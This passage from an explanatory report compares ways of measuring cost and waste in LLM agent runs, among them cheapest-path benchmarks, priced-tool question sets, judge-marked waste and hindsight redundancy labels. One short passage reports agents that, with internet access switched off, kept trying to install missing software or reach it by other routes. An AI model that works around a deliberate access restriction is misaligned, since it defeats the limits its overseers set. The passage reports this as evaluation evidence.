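The gain is large only for the boxes, where the best possible policy scored 0.649. The model followed that policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities, compared with 23% when it didn't. But this comparison is unfair, because nobody could find the best policy without knowing the probabilities. A more informative comparison is with the model when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason before it answered. It then followed the policy in only 20% of games, so it needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason.

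On the questions, the most accurate version of the model earned a lower reward than a version that looked up documents less often. Without reasoning, the model looked up documents for 97.7% of the questions and got 61.9% right, for a reward of 0.244. With reasoning and explicit probabilities, it looked up documents for 65.3% and got 51.2% right, for a reward of 0.293.

Training on the files didn't teach the model to adapt to action costs. Without explicit probabilities, the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at code, even when the cost of code was low. The version with probabilities changed its approach as the cost of code rose. Its advantage over the version without them was statistically significant when code cost half as much as a test or the same, but not when it cost two or four times as much. This makes sense because testing first is a good strategy when the cost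 of code is high.

A much simpler program that switched between two fixed strategies according to the code price might have done about as well. Ding and colleagues also tried both strategies, one that always tests first and one that uses the probabilities to guess first. The trained model with probabilities wasn't significantly better than guessing first at the three lower code prices, or than testing first at the highest one. In more complex tasks, people may not know which strategies to switch between. A model that could work this out would be more useful there, but these experiments don't show whether the trained model could.

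Misleading probabilities can lower reward more than uninformative ones. When Ding and colleagues replaced the predictions about file formats with uniform ones, which contain no information, the trained model's reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. When they gave it predictions that assigned 95% probability to a wrong option, the reward fell to 0.203.

### What a low score can mean

An agent can get a low net score because it has a poor stopping rule, because it has poor estimates, or because it carries out a good decision badly. The score alone may not separate them. Consider three agents that hold plan B, worth 75, and can pay 10 for a search with a 40% chance of finding plan A:

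- The first knows the odds but searches anyway, because its rule is to keep looking until it has the best plan. It averages 71.
- The second stops whenever a search isn't worth its cost, but believes that this one will succeed 90% of the time. It expects to gain 13.5 for 10 units, so it searches and also averages 71.
- The third correctly decides to use plan B, but opens the wrong pages and repeats a query. Its action cost is 29 instead of 25, and its score is 71.

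A tester can tell the three agents apart by changing one thing at a time. If the tester gives them all the true probability, the second agent will stop searching and score 75, while the other two will behave as before. If the tester hides the option of searching, the first agent will also score 75. The third will still score 71, and will need to get better at following a plan.

The true probability is seldom known on a real benchmark, but the tester can estimate it by repeating the search many times. The tester can also ask the agent for its own estimate before it decides. If the agent estimates a 40% chance of success and still gives up 10 units to try to gain 15, its stopping rule is poor, whether or not the search succeeds. If it estimates 90%, searching is a reasonable decision based on a bad estimate, and a better stopping rule wouldn't help.

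## Telling wasteful behaviour from necessary work

A net score deducts points for every unit of cost, including the units the task required. Anyone who wants to lower an agent's cost has to know which part of it the agent could have avoided. Cost, excess and waste are easy to confuse. Cost is everything the run used. Excess is that cost minus the cost of the lowest-cost solution. Waste is work the agent could have left out while still reaching the same result by the same route.

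The three full successes on the supplier task can illustrate the difference. Suppose B paid for a commercial database, while A found the same prices on public web pages. C also took a slightly more expensive route than A, spent 35 units on company archives that turned out not to contain the old prices, and ran several searches twice. With A as the cheapest known solution, the excess of each run breaks down as follows:

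| Run | Total action cost | Excess over A | Repeated searches | Dead ends | More expensive route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 15 | 35 | 10 |

B has an excess of 15 but no waste, because it needed every step to get the answer. If no public web pages had listed the prices, B might have been the lowest-cost solution, with an excess of zero at the same cost of 25. C's repeated searches are plainly waste, but its dead ends are harder to judge. If the archives had a good chance of containing every price, searching them was sensible even though it failed.

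### Comparing a run with a known cheapest path

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses travel-planning tasks for which a program can compute the lowest-cost solution. The agent plans one part of a trip, such as transport or accommodation. It must work out what the traveller wants, search for candidates, filter them in one or more steps and choose one, in that order. An atomic tool performs one step, and a composite tool performs several consecutive steps in a single call. The agent can see the cost of every tool.

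Tool costs vary by task. An atomic tool costs a random amount between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool costs the sum of its atomic tools' costs, plus or minus a small random amount. The benchmark leaves out the tool that would do the whole task in one call, so there are 15 ways to divide five steps among tools and 127 ways to divide eight. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest division.

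In one of the paper's examples, the cheapest path uses two tools, which cost 40.73 and 42.67, for a total of 83.40. The agent uses three different tools, which cost 22.22, 38.55 and 23.56, for a total of 84.33. Three measures compare the two paths:

- The cost gap is the agent's cost minus the cheapest cost, here 0.93.
- The edit distance is the smallest number of calls one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's path into the cheapest one. Here it is 3, for two replacements and one deletion. Dividing by the length of the longer path gives a normalised distance of 3/3 = 1, the maximum.
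- The exact-match rate is the share of runs that follow the cheapest path call for call. This run doesn't count towards it.

By the last two measures, the agent's path could hardly be worse, but it cost only 1.1% more than the cheapest one.

The table shows some results for five-step tasks. Completion is the share of runs with the right final answer, whatever the path. The greedy rule always picks the tool with the lowest price per step.

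| Model | Completion | Exact match | Average cost gap | Cost gap without redundant calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 0.312 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | 0.249 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.9% | 17.9% | 2.221 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | 1.179 | 0.228 |
| Greedy rule | – | 10.8% | 0.269 | 0.269 |

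GPT-5's exact-match rate is higher than its completion rate because an agent can call the lowest-cost sequence of tools and still misunderstand what the traveller wants. All these figures exclude runs that never reached the final step.

GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks but found the lowest-cost path in only 14%, little better than the greedy rule. Without redundant calls, however, its paths cost an average of only 0.228 units more than the lowest-cost path, or about 0.2% of the roughly 100 units an average five-step task costs. The exact-match rate measures whether a model can find the best of several paths with almost equal costs, which tests careful planning more than avoidance of waste.

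Longer tasks were much harder. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5's exact-match rate fell to 74.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 35.2%, while three Qwen models stayed below 7%. Liu and colleagues also counted how many of the possible paths each model wrote out before choosing. Models that listed a larger share of the paths tended to do better, and that share fell as tasks got longer.

In the main test, the random amounts in the composite prices are typically only one or two tenths of a unit, so an agent has to add up each path exactly to find the cheapest. When Liu and colleagues made these amounts larger, models' exact-match rates rose, probably because a model could then spot the cheapest path without calculating every total. But if the amounts were ten times as large, the same mistake would cost ten times as much. An agent could therefore find the cheapest path more often and still overpay by more on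 average.

### A few repeated calls can dominate the average

DeepSeek-V3.1 has by far the largest average cost gap in the table, at 2.22 units. Excluding runs with redundant calls reduces the gap to 0.20. Redundant calls include calling a tool again after it has worked and continuing after the task is finished. A single repeat adds at least 15 units, about 75 times the average gap in the other runs, so a few repeats can outweigh hundreds of slightly wrong choices. Liu and colleagues counted 16 repeated calls by DeepSeek-V3.1 across 381 test tasks.

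Redundant calls can reverse a ranking. On eight-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller average gap than GPT-5 (0.127 against 0.311), but without the redundant calls, GPT-5 had the smaller gap (0.029 against 0.116).

Users pay for repeated calls like any others, so the full average better reflects what they spend. The restricted average shows how well a model chooses among paths when it keeps track of what it has done. The two problems need different fixes, perhaps a better record of completed steps for DeepSeek-V3.1 and better price comparisons for GPT-4o.

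Neither average includes invalid calls, such as calls to a tool before the agent has the information the tool needs. About a fifth of the calls by both DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o were invalid. Outside a simulation, those calls would still use tokens and time.

### When prices change during a run

In other CostBench tests, a tool may fail partway through a run, the traveller's wishes may change, some composite tools may disappear, or all the prices may change. Price changes lowered performance the most. GPT-5's exact-match rate fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40, and in the hardest price-change test GPT-5 matched the cheapest path only 34.9% of the time. Tool failures altered the cheapest path more than price changes did, but the agent received a message when a tool failed, whereas it had to notice new prices itself.

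After each change, the benchmark recomputes the cheapest path from the agent's current position, so it evaluates the agent's earlier choices by the prices in force when it made them. Liu and colleagues don't use total cost in these tests because an agent that chose badly could end up with a lower total if prices later moved in its favour.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the scores are poor evidence about current agents, but the method is still in use. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for example, gives the agent a set of priced tools and the task of finding the path with the lowest total cost.

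### When spending more is right

All complete paths in CostBench lead to the same result, so an agent that finishes can't have spent too little, as it could in many real tasks. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) mixes questions that an agent can answer at low cost with questions that need more expensive research. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a wider web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260.

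A call to a deep-research tool can be necessary for one question and wasteful for another. One question is which comics brand a song from a 1977 album refers to, and the documents at hand don't contain the answer. A simple program that only searches those documents uses 82 units and fails, while one that always calls the deep-research tool uses 322 and succeeds. Another question is who introduced a 14th-century notation system, and a document at hand contains the name. The search-only program answers correctly with 82 units. The deep-research program gets the same answer but uses 364, well over the budget of 90.

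(These programs could read the correct answer once they reached the right source, so their results show that the tasks work as intended, not how well an agent would do.)

GPT-5.4 didn't use deep research on any of the 115 questions that required it. Of the three models tested with these priced tools, it had the lowest average cost but the highest cost per success. The other two, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went over budget on 74% and 99% of the questions where a cheap search was enough. Telling GPT-5.4 that its budget was now large enough to pay for deep research raised its use of the tool only from 0% to 3%.

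Because of such cases, Wu and colleagues report success rates separately for two groups of tasks, one of which mainly rewards keeping action costs low, and use the lower rate as a summary. A program that almost always chose research with high action costs had a success rate of 76.3% overall, but only 12.2% on the tasks that reward low costs. The designers chose the preferred path for each task without proving it optimal, so an agent might find one with lower action costs.

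### Measuring waste by removing it

For most agent tasks, nobody can compute a cheapest path. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, start instead from a finished run and ask what one could delete from it without losing useful work. They divide the removable content into four kinds:

- **Restating** repeats information that the agent already has, such as copying out the list of suppliers before every search.
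- **A duplicate fetch** retrieves the same unchanged information again.
- **Padding** adds nothing, such as announcing a search just before running it.
- **A detour** is a step that looked reasonable but proved unnecessary, such as C's search of the archives.

Strict waste consists of restating, duplicate fetches and padding, which an agent could have avoided with what it knew at the time. Zeng and colleagues count detours separately because some exploration is unavoidable.

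A language model judge reads the whole trajectory, without being told whether the run succeeded, and quotes every passage it considers removable. A program then deletes those passages and counts the remaining tokens. Under the judge's instructions, rereading an unchanged file is a duplicate fetch, but rerunning a test after editing the code isn't, because the old result no longer holds. Copying out the rule that a basic ticket can't be refunded is restating, but concluding that this customer's ticket can't be refunded is useful work.

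The study covered six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in customer service, programming and general tool use. About 18% of the output tokens were waste, and detours were the largest part of it for almost every model. The share of waste differed more between benchmarks than between models. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more output than another agent needed in total to solve the same task.

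That 18% isn't the share of the bill, because each new request also adds a charge for processing earlier text again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* cites an analysis in which stored earlier text accounted for about 59.5% of the estimated cost. A wasted sentence can therefore cost more near the start of a run than at the end.

### Testing whether the removed text mattered

Zeng and colleagues tested the judge's decisions by deleting what it had marked and letting the agent carry on. They used Kimi-K3 because it exposes its full reasoning. In the first experiment, they deleted the strict waste up to a certain point in the run and resumed from there. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, and MCP-Atlas, where they have many unfamiliar tools.

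| Benchmark | Point of removal | Share of the agent's earlier text removed | Solved without removal | Solved after removal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | A quarter of the way | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Halfway | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three quarters of the way | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
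| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The exception is the first turn on MCP-Atlas, where nine runs went from success to failure and none went the other way. If the deleted text had made no difference, changes in either direction would have been equally likely, and nine changes in the same direction would occur in only about 1 in 256 experiments. So some of the text that the judge called waste was probably useful, perhaps because restating the request at the start helps the model decide which of the many tools it will need.

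In the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues sampled the agent's next action 16 times with the marked reasoning and 16 times without it. Deleting the marked text significantly changed the distribution of actions in 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. At the significance level they used, about 5% of turns would show a change by chance, so only the MCP-Atlas figure suggests a noticeable effect. Deleting all earlier reasoning changed the distribution in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

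The third experiment deleted restated text and padding from the model's reasoning at every turn. The model then wrote its answer or tool call again from what was left:

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified, solved | MCP-Atlas, solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The agent clearly didn't need much of the deleted text after writing it, but this doesn't prove that it could have saved 41–46% of its reasoning tokens. Writing a sentence that repeats the question, for example, may have helped it reach the conclusion in the next sentence, which the judge kept. A stronger test would train or instruct the agent not to write such text, then compare its success rate and total cost.

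The first and third experiments also left detours in place. Since detours were the largest category for almost every model, these experiments don't directly support most of the 18% estimate.

### High costs with little waste

Removing waste from a run doesn't show whether the whole run was worth its cost. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from high to maximum effort used another 0.80 million tokens without measurably improving the success rate. On tasks that the model solved at both levels, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The judge rated most of the extra reasoning as useful, although the agent had solved those tasks without it.

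When the testers switched off internet access, agents kept trying to install missing software or reach it some other way. They produced much more output, but the judge found a lower share of waste because each new attempt seemed reasonable. Every extra attempt would still have lowered a net score.

Some waste comes from the software around the model. Three agent programs started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors and repeated attempts in many runs. Other waste comes from the model itself. Whichever program it ran in, Kimi-K3 often wrote out what it remembered as a project's original fix, then abandoned it. Running the same model in several programs helps a tester find out whether the program or the model needs fixing.

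### Useless in hindsight

*TrajEvolve* (2026) identifies redundant steps in hindsight, by deleting each one and replaying the rest of the run. In one simulated household task, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table and looks in two drawers before finding the knife elsewhere. The task still succeeds without the visits to the drawers, so the method labels the four steps spent on them redundant, even though the agent didn't yet know where the knife was.

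But the agent didn't know where the knife was. Suppose it was equally likely to be in any of three drawers. An agent that searches as efficiently as possible will open one, two or three drawers equally often, or two on average. An agent that already knew the location would open one. In hindsight, half of the average search is redundant, although no agent with the same information could do better. An average of two drawers would be a fairer reference.

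One way to avoid this problem is to judge each action only by what the agent could have known beforehand. Looking in an unopened drawer is then reasonable, while looking again in a drawer the agent has already found empty is redundant. An agent may repeat such a search if its memory doesn't keep what it has seen. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a memory designed to keep these findings. They report that its rate of redundant actions on household tasks was 17.7 percentage points lower than with an earlier method.

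Hindsight labels are still useful for training and planning. If the knife is usually on the counter, an agent can learn from many runs to look there first. Hindsight labels are less suitable for scoring a single run, because they penalise bad luck.

Information can also be useful when the agent reads it but useless later. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 100 runs of a leading coding agent. An agent might need to read many files to find the one with a bug. Once it has found the bug, most of the text from the other files is unnecessary, so keeping that text and paying to process it is wasteful.

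Repeated text alone is weak evidence that a step was needless. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the observations in a set of GPT-5.6-Luna coding runs overlapped with another observation from the same run. A test that the agent runs before and after an edit can print almost the same text both times, but the second run may still confirm the fix. One could remove the duplicate text from the agent's memory without removing the test.

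### Dividing the excess by the minimum

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, use a ratio to compare excess costs across tasks of different sizes. Their Agent Cognitive Redundancy Ratio is

(c − c<sub>min</sub>) / c<sub>min</sub>

where c is the cost of a successful run and c<sub>min</sub> is the cost of the cheapest run that is reliable enough. If A is the cheapest supplier run, the ratio is 1.5 for B and 6 for C. Dividing the full cost by the minimum gives 2.5 and 7, which is always one more. The ratio scores of 0.40 and 0.14 from earlier contain the same information, since each is 1 divided by the redundancy ratio plus 1.

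The name "redundancy" is slightly misleading, because the ratio measures all excess. B's ratio is 1.5, although nothing in B can be deleted. B has no waste by the removal method, while C has 15 / 70 = 21% strict waste, or 71% if detours count too.

Yin and Feng calculated the ratio for 121 simulated code edits. Their cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and the number of files read in full. The simulation contains no language model, so its agents are fixed procedures that differ only in what they look at:

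| Procedure | Tasks solved | Average cost | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Search, then edit what was found | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 |
| Search, then follow connections between files | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| Estimate the size of the task, start small, expand if a check fails | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheapest possible run | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

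The ratio covers only successful runs, because a failed run isn't efficient just because it took few actions. The second procedure's ratio of 1.29 therefore doesn't reflect its failure on a third of the tasks.

The procedure that reads everything had a ratio of 22.1 on the simplest edits and 5.4 on the most complex. Yin and Feng acknowledge that the difference is partly arithmetic. Reading all the files takes about the same amount of work whatever the task, and dividing a similar excess by the smaller minimum for simple edits gives a larger ratio.

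The lowest-cost run also benefits from hindsight. In 18 of the tasks, the instructions suggest a small change, but another file depends on the code. An agent using the procedure that starts small finds this dependency only when a check fails. On the most complex tasks, that procedure's ratio was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the procedure that follows connections from the start. Part of that excess is the work of discovering a dependency that the reference solution already took into account.

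The differences were much smaller with a real model. Yin and Feng had GPT-4o make five edits to a small software library under three sets of instructions, with three runs of each combination. Even when told to read everything first, GPT-4o opened only one to four of the ten files on average. When told to start small, it used 18% fewer tokens than when told to read everything and 4% fewer than with ordinary instructions. It succeeded in 93% of runs when told to start small, 80% when told to read everything and 100% with ordinary instructions, but with 15 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o is also an old model. The ratio of 12.9 therefore describes an extreme procedure rather than how an agent typically behaves.

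The minimum can also be too low for any real agent to reach. For one of the simplest edits, Yin and Feng put the minimum at 212 tokens, based on the size of the text the agent has to handle. GPT-4o used between 4,121 and 4,708, about 20 times as many. But its count includes the instructions and everything the model had to process again with each call, so much of the difference is probably unavoidable for any agent that runs on a language model. A more useful minimum would be the fewest tokens an actual agent has used in a successful run.

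### How far to trust the judge

Estimates of waste depend heavily on what the judge counts as waste. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model classified 61.0% of a small model's tool calls as removable, and 68.0% in a separate set of runs. Those figures include calls the agent could have merged with a neighbouring call, such as two searches that one query could have covered. Zeng and colleagues count tokens instead of calls and have no separate category for merging, so their 18% doesn't show that their agents were less wasteful.

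The wording of the judge's instructions also affects what it marks as waste. Zeng and colleagues tell their judge to quote every removable passage, and that leaving a passage unmarked means claiming the agent needed it. This probably makes the judge less likely to miss waste but more likely to mark useful passages as removable, which may have happened in the first turn on MCP-Atlas.

A judge's errors don't always cancel out. EcoAgent-Bench uses a language model to judge whether answers are correct. A person checked 96 of its decisions and agreed with 91.7%. In all eight disagreements, the model had accepted an answer that the person rejected. If a judge of waste had a similar bias, a larger sample of runs would make its estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

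Models are also hard to compare because a judge can only assess text it can see. Kimi-K3 exposes all its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a summary and the Claude models in the study provide none. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare the models on their visible responses and tool calls. A model that does a lot of wasteful hidden reasoning could look efficient in that comparison, though its total cost would still include that reasoning.

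Deleting steps and rerunning the task is a good check on a judge, but it can mislabel steps that duplicate each other. Suppose an agent looks up the same price twice and needs it once. Deleting either look-up changes nothing, so testing one step at a time would mark both as redundant, but deleting both would ruin the answer. TrajEvolve handles this by leaving out the steps already found redundant while it tests the next one. Another solution is to share the credit. A Shapley value averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added, so if the answer is worth 100 points, each look-up gets 50.

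Replays also need the same starting conditions as the original run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* points out that irreversible actions, hidden state and changing external services can make a run impossible to reconstruct from its text. A tester can reset a simulator so that the knife is back in the drawer, but can't unsend an email. Even in a simulator, a language model may act differently the second time, so one failed replay doesn't prove that the deleted step was necessary. The tester has to repeat the run both with and without the step, which can cost more than the step itself, so it makes sense to check only a random sample of the judge's decisions, plus any type of step that accounts for a large share of the cost.
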